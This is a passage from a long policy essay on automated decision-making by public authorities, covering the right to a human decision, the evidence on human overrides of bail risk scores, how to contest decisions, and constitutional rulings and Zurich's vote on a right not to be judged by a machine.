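The true cause of a decision matters when the authority has discretion or may have acted for a forbidden reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. Officials had cited the enforcement of voting rights, but emails and memos between several people showed that the commerce secretary had decided on the question first and looked for a justification later. A model that produces a result and its justification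 in a few seconds leaves no such records.

A model does allow another kind of proof, because an authority can change only the surnames in 1,000 old files and run them through it again. If 30 outcomes change, more than would differ between identical runs, surnames influence the results even if no letter mentions them. Researchers can send similar fictitious applications to human officials, but they cannot make the same official decide the same case again with no memory of it. The housing applicant has only her own letter, so someone with access to the model has to run the test for her.

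## The right to a human decision-maker

Only a person can satisfy a right to a human decision, whereas software can in principle hold a hearing and write a statement of reasons. Proposals differ on when a person must step in. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three forms: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out of the machine in favour of a human, and a right to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decisions. China, the European Union, the United States, Canada and the African Union are among those that have endorsed some version of the right, often in ethics guidelines.

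### Review, opting out and exclusion

| | Who must act | When | What the state pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | The person affected | After the decision | Reviewers for the cases people bring |
| Opting out | The person affected | Before the decision | A second, human-run service alongside the software |
| Exclusion | The legislature or a court | Before the authority introduces the software | An official for every case |

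Review is usually the cheapest form, and it can work well when someone takes it seriously. Huq recounts that Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one person investigated the result. But the harm has already begun by the time a review starts, and Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that many people lack the means or the knowledge to ask for one.

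People can avoid the harm of an automated decision by opting out, provided they know the decision is coming. German taxpayers can in effect opt out by filling in the explanation field on their tax return. People cannot opt out of a fraud check they have not heard about, so a right to opt out suits applications better than enforcement. It may also appeal most to people with weak claims, if officials make more mistakes in applicants' favour than the software does.

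Exclusion is the strongest and most expensive form because it protects people without requiring them to act. Farooqui (2026) proposes it for the courts in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*. The German and Finnish rules against fully automating discretionary decisions are a milder version. So is a Canadian directive that requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, though software may still advise the official.

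When the state replaces software with a human, it also loses whatever the software did better. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave in to public pressure and stopped using software that was highly effective at locating defective water pipes. The human judgement that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most firmly on a human decision-maker where the stakes are highest, given the evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport.

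### People inside the machine's decision

All three forms assume that one can tell a human decision from a machine's. But people choose the data a model uses, the outcome it predicts and the score at which the state treats a person differently. These choices matter in the bail software that *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies in a large mid-Atlantic American city. The software gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest.

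The software's designers based the scores on facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges. They used arrests as a stand-in for crime, although arrests also depend on where the police patrol. They also decided that the software should recommend detaining anyone who gets a 6 on the arrest score, whatever their other score, which applies to about 16% of defendants. If the city lowered the cutoff to 5, the software would recommend detaining more people even though its predictions would be the same. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes the choice of such a threshold as normative rather than empirical.

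Human decisions can be mechanical too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment on British bail decisions in which a simple two-factor rule best explained the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Judges in one mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

Huq concludes that the right is about when a human is involved. The person who sets a threshold decides about everyone in advance and cannot know that one tenant uses little water because she is in hospital, but an official who looks at her file before or after the decision can find out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly gives errors in the data and unusual facts in a particular case as reasons for letting a human override a rule.

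### What counts as meaningful involvement

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government software. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely. They suggest that the official must understand how the software works, in addition to the familiar requirements that the official have authority to overrule it and consider all the relevant information.

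An official's state of mind is hard to observe, so courts need other evidence. In September 2025 an Austrian court reconsidered the employment service's model for sorting job seekers, after the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, the factors that counted against finding a decision solely automated were largely working practices. The service trained its advisers to assess cases independently, had them check results routinely and discuss them with the job seeker, kept records, and offered an independent review.

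Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislation can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under Article 26, an authority that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

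These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest for benefit, asylum and policing systems, because the EU postponed that part of the Act. Article 14 also does not entitle anyone to a human decision. A claimant whose reviewer had no training could complain to the supervisory authority, but the article does not give her the right to a new decision by a different person.

These standards all describe the reviewer's position and working methods, but none requires evidence that reviewers improve decisions. Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the human plays no real part, which favours officials who overrule it, even at random.

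### Do officials defer too much?

The usual worry about human review is automation bias. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. He also reports that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, so it is doubtful that the awareness required by Article 14 will achieve much.

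More recent evidence suggests that people ignore good advice at least as readily as they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise found little sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In one study they reviewed, the software's recommendations influenced sentencing less over time.

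Recommendations can still affect decisions. Albright, an economist, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges were less afraid of being blamed for a mistake when the software had recommended release. If so, they may follow recommendations without believing them, and teaching them about automation bias would not change that.

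Officials also choose which advice to follow. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers could catch some of the software's errors, but they would also reject correct advice that contradicts a prejudice.

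### Do their overrides help?

It is hard to tell whether judges improve on software because nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released. To address this problem, Angelova and colleagues used the mid-Atlantic city's almost random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the results of their decisions show roughly what would happen if the software alone decided whom to release.

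The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the software's recommendation in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which the recommendation was to detain. For each judge, the researchers compared the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants with the rate the software would have achieved by releasing the same share of people. This separates skill from leniency, since a judge who was only more lenient would do no worse than software set to the same release rate.

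The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin when they overrode it. The 10% who did better than the software overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for similar defendants, but made better use of information it did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher after hearing about a different defendant's arrest for a serious violent offence.

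Nearly all these judges met the legal standards for meaningful involvement. They had full authority to depart from the recommendation, training on the scoring system and a report with additional facts. They frequently disagreed with the software, but most of them made the outcomes worse.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favourable to judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first report on the trial, says that it was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first real-world trial of its kind. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, and saw the software's assessment only in a random selection of cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions differed from the software's recommendation in about 30%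 of cases without the assessment and 25% with it. Seeing the assessment did not make the decisions more accurate, and following the software alone would have led to more errors than the judge made.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In Dane County, the software's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and it too often recommended cash bail for people who would not have reoffended. Part of the fault may therefore lie with the bail threshold, which people had set, rather than with the software's ranking of defendants. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing judges and software at the same release rate. The Dane County researchers also found that a large language model would have decided less accurately than the judge, but they published that result in 2024, and current models are far more capable.

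Research outside the courts also finds that adding a human does not reliably improve decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the human was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for the right to a human decision because it suggests that human review helps least when the software is good.

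### Reviewing every case or only disputed ones

The results of human review depend heavily on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose a reviewer detects 60% of the software's errors but wrongly overturns 3% of its correct decisions. For 1,000 decisions, the results would be as follows:

| | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrong in 10% of cases, official reviews all of them | 100 | 67 |
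| Software wrong in 2% of cases, official reviews all of them | 20 | 37 |
| Software wrong in 2% of cases, official reviews 50 on request | 20 | 12 |

In the second row, the official corrects 12 errors but introduces about 29 new ones, because so many of the decisions were already correct. The third row assumes that 50 people ask for a review, 15 of whom received a wrong decision. The same official corrects nine of those errors and introduces only one. Compulsory approval of every case, which authorities often add to stay outside Article 22, can therefore do harm if the software is accurate enough, while review on request still helps.

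Review on request also lets people supply evidence about past events, an advantage the bail studies could not measure. The judges in those studies were forecasting crime, mostly from a written report. Someone who asks for a review of a benefit decision can bring a letter from a hospital or a former employer, and the official only has to establish what happened. The judges' poor forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how well an official can assess such a letter.

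### Green's critique and the case for better review

Besides the reviewers' mistakes, Green objects that the promise of human review lets authorities introduce software they could not otherwise have defended. When people distrust software because it is inaccurate or ignores something important, the government answers that a human will make the final decision. This calms the opposition, although the human usually cannot fix either defect. Green's example is the *Loomis* judgment, in which the court relied on judges' discretion to make up for the weaknesses of risk scores. He argues that if a system needs frequent overrides to be acceptable, the authority should improve it or stop using it.

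Human oversight also shifts blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed its users. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department's leaders had chosen to use it in the large American city with the highest proportion of Black residents, although it was known to perform poorly on Black faces. The Austrian employment service similarly promoted its model as objective and precise but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

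Defenders of human review reply that most authorities and most experiments have organised it badly. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Most of the studies had not given participants a chance to learn, for instance through feedback afterwards on whether they had been right. Participants who received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice tended to do better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. The finding is tentative because the studies differed in other ways and few varied the feedback deliberately.

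Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and for a time a technical fault produced some wrong scores. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike a reviewer who sees only the software's output, they could compare the score with other information about the family.

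Green accepts that design can help, for example by having officials record a preliminary decision before they see the software's, which makes it harder for them to simply agree with it. But he doubts that any design can overcome the basic difficulty of asking people to check a system that the government adopted because it outperforms them. He would make authorities prove that their form of oversight works before they introduce the software.

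That demand is reasonable but hard to meet, as the defenders' own evidence shows. A bail judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a welfare official seldom finds out that a refusal was wrong unless the person appeals. Authorities would have to create the feedback themselves, for example by mixing test cases with known answers into officials' caseloads and telling them how they did.

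### When the officials lose their skills

A right to a human decision does little good if the remaining officials can no longer decide a case. Green draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argues that automating part of a job can make the rest harder while the operator's skills deteriorate from lack of use. The operator still has to take over when the machine fails, which is when the work is most difficult.

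An office that automates its decisions can quickly lose the expertise that human review requires. Suppose 100 officials decide 100,000 claims a year, or 1,000 each. The office then automates the work, and 2% of applicants ask for a human review. Even if a review takes five times as long as an ordinary decision used to, ten officials can handle all 2,000. These ten know what normal claims look like because they used to decide them. Their successors will see only disputed cases, so they won't learn the job in the same way.

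Better software may speed up the decline by giving people less reason to pay attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistance of varying quality. Those with low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an effect that came from the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI may perform best together when the AI is worse. A government that chose a worse AI for this reason could hardly justify that choice to the people who received wrong decisions because of it.

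A more defensible approach would be for officials to decide a random sample of ordinary claims without seeing the software's result. The office could then compare the two results and investigate any disagreement before telling the applicant. A sample of 2,000 claims a year would require two more full-time posts at the old pace, plus time to investigate disagreements. This would keep reviewers in practice, help new staff learn, and regularly test the software.

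## The right to contest a decision

People who want an automated decision re-examined usually have to start the challenge themselves. American proposals for regulating AI rely mostly on controls over the whole system, such as audits. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should also have a right, modelled on due process, to contest decisions.

Legislatures must decide how much of the procedure to fix in advance. The GDPR gives people a right to contest some decisions but does not specify how. The American Fair Credit Billing Act, another of Kaminski and Urban's case studies, is much more detailed. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. A company that breaks the rules forfeits up to $50 of the disputed amount, even if the charge was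 correct. Detailed rules suit large numbers of similar disputes. An open standard adapts more easily to different kinds of decisions, but claimants may have to ask the authority they are challenging what they are entitled to.

### From notice to remedy

A challenge can fail at the outset because the person does not know that software was involved. The tenant flagged for fraud because of her low water consumption might receive only a request for proof of residence. She would send her lease and never learn that she should have explained the water reading. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that British law gives people a right to information about solely automated decisions, but no equivalent right if a human took part. Government bodies are supposed to publish records of the algorithms they use, but the barrister Louise Hooper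 told the same committee that the records are incomplete. Even a complete register would not show whether the city had used a particular system in the tenant's case.

She then needs access to the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which lets people enter different facts into the model and see the result. If the tenant entered a normal water reading and the flag disappeared, she would know what to explain. Her hospital records would be "overruling evidence", their term for relevant facts that the model did not consider. Fraudsters could use the same access to find out how much water to run. The proposal covers only a limited set of relevant inputs, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Article 14 of the Framework Convention would require enough information for a challenge, but the Convention is not yet in force.

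The next requirement is a forum that can decide the case in time to help. In the last quarter of 2025, the British immigration tribunal received 32,000 new appeals, 48% more than a year earlier, and concluded 14,000, according to EIN, an information service on immigration law. Appeals took an average of 58 weeks. The tribunal had 139,000 open cases, which would take about two and a half years to clear at that quarter's pace, even with no new appeals. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* estimates that 35% more capacity would have prevented the growth in the immigration backlog since 2021–22, and that 13% more would have been enough for social security.

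The standard of review is how closely the forum examines the decision. A British social security tribunal can decide a claim afresh, whereas judicial review mainly concerns whether the authority acted lawfully. American courts accept the Social Security Administration's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, even if the judges would have decided differently. This deference makes more sense when an experienced official has weighed the evidence than when a statistical model has produced the finding, because a model that is reliable on average may pass a lenient test even when it is wrong about the person in court.

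A person contesting a decision may also need it suspended until the challenge is resolved. The Fair Credit Billing Act prevents a card company from collecting a disputed amount while it investigates. Under American copyright law, by contrast, an online platform that wants protection from liability removes a user's material when a copyright owner complains, and if the user objects, it normally waits at least ten business days before restoring it. German law generally suspends an administrative decision when someone objects, but not a demand for taxes or other public charges. Suspension would keep the tenant's rent paid, but it wouldn't help a first-time applicant, who has no payments to continue and would need an interim payment or a quick hearing.

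Even a successful challenge may not bring an adequate remedy. If a tribunal cancels a refusal of benefits and sends the case back, the office may run the same software on the same data and refuse again. The tribunal can avoid this by making the new decision itself and ordering back payment. But back payment does not return an evicted tenant's flat, and other agencies that received a fraud flag may still have it in their files.

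### When a second examination helps

Suppose software issues 1,000 refusals, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time re-examines them all. The reviewer reverses 18 of the wrong refusals but also 98 of the 980 correct ones, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 100.

Now suppose the same software has issued 5,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong. Only 100 people appeal, but people with good grounds are more likely to do so, and 30 of those who appeal were wrongly refused.

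| | Wrong refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of all 1,000 refusals, 20 wrong | 18 | 98 | +80 |
| Review of 100 appeals, 30 wrong | 27 | 7 | −20 |

If a share *q* of the reviewed refusals is wrong and the reviewer is right with probability *a*, review reduces the number of errors when

*a* × *q* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *q*),

which simplifies to *q* > 1 − *a*. The share of wrong refusals among the cases must therefore exceed the reviewer's own error rate. This reviewer errs in 10% of cases, so review helps if more than 10% of the refusals are wrong.

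New information can help even without selection. If all 1,000 people sent in documents that made the reviewer 99% accurate, the reviewer would reverse nearly all of the 20 wrong refusals and about ten correct ones, which would halve the errors. Appeals therefore improve accuracy when they select the doubtful cases or bring evidence the software did not have. Having an official reread the same files for a random group of people does neither.

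The calculation treats a wrong refusal and a wrong payment as equally harmful. If a wrong refusal does more than about five and a half times as much harm as a wrong payment, even reviewing all 1,000 cases is worthwhile.

It also assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's. Suppose 20 of the 30 wrongly refused appellants lost because of a false entry in the population register, and the reviewer trusts the register too. The reviewer would then reverse only nine wrong refusals while still reversing seven correct ones, a net gain of two correct decisions. A second language model used as the reviewer could likewise repeat the first one's errors if the two were trained on similar data.

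### How often people appeal and win

In Medicare Advantage, a branch of the American public health insurance programme for older people, few people appeal refusals of coverage even though most appeals succeed. Private insurers run it with public money and often decide in advance whether to cover a treatment. According to the health research organisation KFF, they refused about 3.2 million requests in full or in part in 2023, though not all of these refusals involved software. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly, so appeals changed fewer than one in ten refusals.

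The success rate probably overstates how often the refusals were wrong, as with the budgets that Idaho reconsidered. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor supplies a missing document. But some patients who gave up would have won.

In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, the plaintiffs allege that software which predicts how long patients need care after leaving hospital has an error rate of 90%, because more than nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. To measure the error rate, an authority would have to re-examine a random sample of all refusals, appealed or not. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. In 2025 a federal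 judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues treat predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models give different predictions for the same person, as a ground for challenging a decision. Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that make the same number of mistakes, but about different people.

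Suppose an office trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would accept her. If the facts on file justify accepting her, 70 models are wrong about her, and if they justify refusing her, 30 are wrong. The office could have picked any of the models, so the risk that it picked one that is wrong about her is at least 30%. This assumes that the data about her are correct and that the office has no good reason to prefer the model it picked.

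This evidence does not prove that she should win, because most of the models support the refusal. The office could also object that every cut-off produces disagreement about people close to it. This is fair if the cut-off is 50% and the models' estimates for her all lie between 48% and 52%. It is less convincing if they range from 20% to 90%, because little can then be inferred about her from the available data. I think multiplicity alone gives her a good argument for an individual examination, but a good argument for reversal only if most of the models would have accepted her.

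Even when the models agree, the decision may be wrong. They all learned from the same records, so if her file contains the wrong income, all 100 may wrongly refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues want authorities to tell people how much equally good models disagree about them, and argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. An applicant could hardly produce it herself, because she would need the training data and the skill to build the other models.

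### Faults that affect thousands

An individual challenge can expose a general fault, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out, but it often doesn't. Suppose a coding error causes 1,000 of an office's 50,000 refusals. If 50 of those 1,000 people appeal and their cases are split evenly among 25 judges, each judge sees two and may take both for isolated mistakes. The authority can also avoid a ruling on its method by conceding strong appeals one at a time. The Australian government did not appeal when tribunal members rejected Robodebt's income averaging, so for years no court ruled on it.

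Some faults cannot be detected from a single case. Lefley told the Joint Committee that police had used a facial recognition algorithm for more than a year before the Home Office released evidence that it was far less accurate for Black women than for white women. A woman whom the police wrongly arrested could not have discovered this disparity from her own file. In other cases, each person loses too little to justify an appeal. If an error costs 10,000 people $200 each and an appeal costs $300 in time and fees, nobody has a financial reason to appeal, although together they lose $2 million.

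Collective actions spread the cost of lawyers and experts over everyone affected. They can also put records from thousands of cases before the court, and lead to an order to change the system or to compensation for people who never appealed. Software can make such actions easier to bring, because claimants who all lost benefits through the same line of code can more easily show a common cause. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), by contrast, the US Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women, largely because local managers had decided pay and promotion at their own discretion.

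*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. A tenants' association might then challenge the use of water readings without waiting for a member to lose a benefit. But people need individual challenges as well as collective ones, because a collective action cannot establish whether a particular tenant was in hospital, and it can take many years, as the Idaho litigation did.

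Hooper made a related suggestion to the Joint Committee, which was to try AI first on those with the power to complain, such as companies in the commercial courts, and extend it to welfare or housing only if it works for them. Well-funded challengers would find many faults early, but not those that arise only in cases involving irregular work or shared housing.

### Appeals written by AI

Language models make appeals easier to write, and complaint bodies already report the effects. The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase* reports that the Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, estimated that its workload had grown by 70% in three years, partly because of AI-assisted claims. These claims are often longer and more complex, and some are inaccurate. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment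 Tribunal* reports that new single claims in British employment tribunals rose by 39% in 2025/26, while concluded cases fell by 12%. The open caseload grew by 55%. Lawyers in HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk* say they increasingly see employees use AI to draft claims, but the British figures do not show how much of the growth AI caused.

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, has received replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision. According to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, the service does not yet consider this a major operational problem. Its chief operating officer said AI could help people, including some vulnerable and neurodivergent consumers, explain their complaints more clearly.

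Most of this evidence concerns disputes with employers and banks, but people who challenge the state can use the same tools. The tools' effect on accuracy depends on who starts to appeal. Suppose AI raises the number of appeals in the earlier example from 100 to 400, and the number of wrongly refused people among them from 30 to 60. The reviewer now reverses 54 wrong refusals and 34 correct ones. The net reduction in errors is still 20, although the reviewer handles four times as many appeals. Yet twice as many wrongly refused people receive what the state owes them, and many of the new appellants may be people who could not have written an appeal on their own. If an authority made appeals harder again to reduce its caseload, it would probably exclude these people first.

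### The Joint Committee's proposals

The Joint Committee published its report on AI and human rights in September 2026. It found that people's right to an effective remedy is at risk because they often do not know how authorities use AI and lack effective ways to challenge the results. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the report makes 20 formal recommendations. The main one is for a dedicated AI bill that would also give full effect to the Framework Convention.

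In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a bill that would require organisations to state when they use AI in systems with significant effects, and to explain fully and clearly what they use it for. The committee also wants stronger and clearer safeguards for automated decisions, and it does not consider human involvement meaningful just because a human is present. A single independent regulator would receive concerns about AI, monitor harms and punish violations. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before use.

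The duty to disclose would address the failure of notice that Lefley described, including when an official takes part in the decision. A regulator that receives complaints from the whole country could also recognise a fault that 25 separate judges would miss. But a claimant still needs a body that can reverse the refusal of her claim, and a regulator's investigation cannot replace a tribunal with enough judges.

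The government has preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, who know their own sectors. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in evidence to the committee, published by the UK Parliament, that regulation works better when it addresses specific risks and that existing laws, such as those on privacy, already apply to AI developers. The government's response to the report was due by 14 November 2026. The deadline passed without one, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and researchers urged the prime minister to act.

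## Which guarantees have constitutional status

The AI bill that the Joint Committee wants would be an ordinary statute, not a constitutional guarantee, so a later Parliament could repeal it. In the EU and the United States, the rights to reasons, to be heard and to contest a decision already have constitutional status to some degree, but the right to a human decision does not.

| | EU constitutional law | American constitutional law |
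|---|---|---|
| Human decision | No general right | No general right |
| Reasons | A general principle of good administration | Notice with reasons, if due process applies |
| Hearing | A general principle, open to proportionate restrictions | A hearing whose timing and form depend on the balancing test |
| Contesting the decision | An effective remedy before a tribunal (Article 47 of the Charter) | Usually a chance to dispute the loss, before or after it happens |

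The EU guarantees bind national authorities only when they act within the scope of EU law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data but does not mention automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR does cover them, but it is legislation. Constitutional limits on automated decisions therefore have to come from other sources. Courts have derived some limits from older rights, and voters and parliaments have tried to write new rights.

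### Limits derived from older rights

France's Constitutional Council considered the question in June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC. A new law let authorities decide individual cases solely by algorithm much more often than before. Its challengers argued that authorities doing so would give up their own judgement of each case, and that nobody could know in advance which rules a self-learning system would apply.

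The Council rejected the first argument, reasoning that an authority keeps its power if the algorithm follows rules and criteria it has set beforehand. It upheld the law because of the conditions attached to it. For example, an authority may not decide by algorithm alone if it uses sensitive data, or if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. The second argument had more success, as the Council held that an authority must control its system well enough to explain each result in detail. This rules out relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval.

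Slovakia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 on eKasa, a system that connects businesses' cash registers to the tax authority. Members of parliament had challenged the collection of this data and its use to rate taxpayers by risk. The court accepted that the state may use such technology but found the legal safeguards inadequate. It held that people must know that the automated assessment exists and what it can lead to, and must be able to defend themselves against its errors. Because individuals cannot detect every fault, the court also required independent supervision of the system as a whole.

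In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police software that links separate databases and searches them for connections. Hesse was already using such software, and Hamburg had passed a law allowing it. The court relied on the right to informational self-determination, which it had derived in 1983 from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. It held that automated analysis interferes with this right because the police reuse data they collected for another purpose and because the analysis can produce new knowledge about a person. For example, it might show that a witness to one crime is a contact of a suspect in another.

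The justification the police need depends on the amount and kind of data and the method of analysis. Hamburg and Hesse both allowed far-reaching analysis to prevent serious crimes without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The court therefore declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. It added that the police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, because their results are hard to trace. Neither this court nor the Dutch court in the SyRI case had to determine whether the software made a decision.

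The EU Court of Justice's limits on passenger screening (C-817/19) rest partly on the EU Charter and partly on the wording of the passenger data directive. The Court interpreted the directive in light of the Charter rights to privacy and data protection. But the directive already required human review of each match and the use of "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court relied on that term to exclude self-learning systems. It also made the constitutional argument that if nobody can establish why a program picked out a passenger, the passenger can hardly challenge the result, which endangers the right to an effective remedy. This argument would still apply if the EU removed "pre-determined" from the directive, but it is unclear how much it would require on its own.

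None of these rulings establishes a general right to have a person decide. The courts treated human control as a means of protecting privacy, legal certainty and access to a remedy. A government could therefore argue that other safeguards, such as independent testing combined with explanations that people can check, achieve the same thing.

### Zurich's vote on being judged by a machine

The Swiss canton of Zurich has held a popular vote on a constitutional right to a human decision. The Pirate Party, a small digital-rights party, needed 6,000 signatures to force the vote and submitted more than 9,800 valid ones in August 2024, according to Kanton Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung* (2025).

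The initiative called for a fundamental right to digital integrity, alongside the existing right to physical and mental integrity. Kantonsrat Zürich's *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden vom 11. April 2025* (2025), a report by a committee of the cantonal parliament, lists the six rights that were to follow from it. One was a right "not to be judged by a machine". The others were rights to be forgotten, to live offline, to information security, to protection from the use of data about one's digital life without consent, and not to be monitored, measured and analysed.

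The committee sympathised with these aims but found the wording too absolute. By eight votes to seven it backed a milder counter-proposal, which Swiss voters can choose instead on the same ballot. Under the counter-proposal, a natural person, not an algorithm alone, would as a rule make decisions that restrict constitutional fundamental rights. Parliament rejected the initiative by 170 votes to 5 and adopted the counter-proposal by 100 to 75. The cantonal government opposed both.

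#### What the two clauses would have covered

The clauses differ less than they appear to. Regierungsrat Zürich's *Antrag des Regierungsrates vom 11. Dezember 2024* (2024), the government's report to parliament, interprets the initiative's clause as applying only to fully automated decisions that affect fundamental rights. On that reading, an official could still use a risk score, and software could still handle steps that don't affect anyone's rights. The main difference is that the counter-proposal expressly allowed exceptions with the words "as a rule".

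Either clause might have missed important decisions. An automated tax penalty takes someone's money and so restricts the right to property. But only a statute promises a housing allowance, so if software refuses one, a court might find that no fundamental right was restricted. The tenant whose benefit stopped because of her low water consumption could argue that the data match interfered with her privacy, but that is a different complaint from losing the benefit. The clauses would also have done little about an official who signs whatever the software recommends, unless judges interpreted "solely" as strictly as the data protection authorities do.

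Both texts were general proposals, so if voters had accepted one, the canton would still have had to draft the final wording of the constitutional article. That article could have bound only cantonal and municipal authorities, since the Swiss federation regulates how companies and federal agencies use personal data.

#### The arguments for and against

Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025) records the parliamentary debate. Benjamin Krähenmann of the Greens argued that people often cannot find out how algorithmic systems work or which data they use, which makes the state's actions impossible to follow. He wanted a human to make the final decision, partly to protect people from discrimination. Nicola Yuste, a Social Democrat, said that as far as her party knew, no authority in Zurich left such decisions entirely to an algorithm,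 but that legislators should set the limit in advance.

Gabriel Mäder of the Green Liberals supported the clause because he wanted more automation. His party expects large efficiency gains from algorithmic systems, and the government had named child protection, maintenance payments and criminal prosecution as areas with great potential for AI. Mäder thought people would accept such systems only if they could follow and challenge the results. He also thought a fundamental right should appear prominently in the constitution rather than in the details of a statute.

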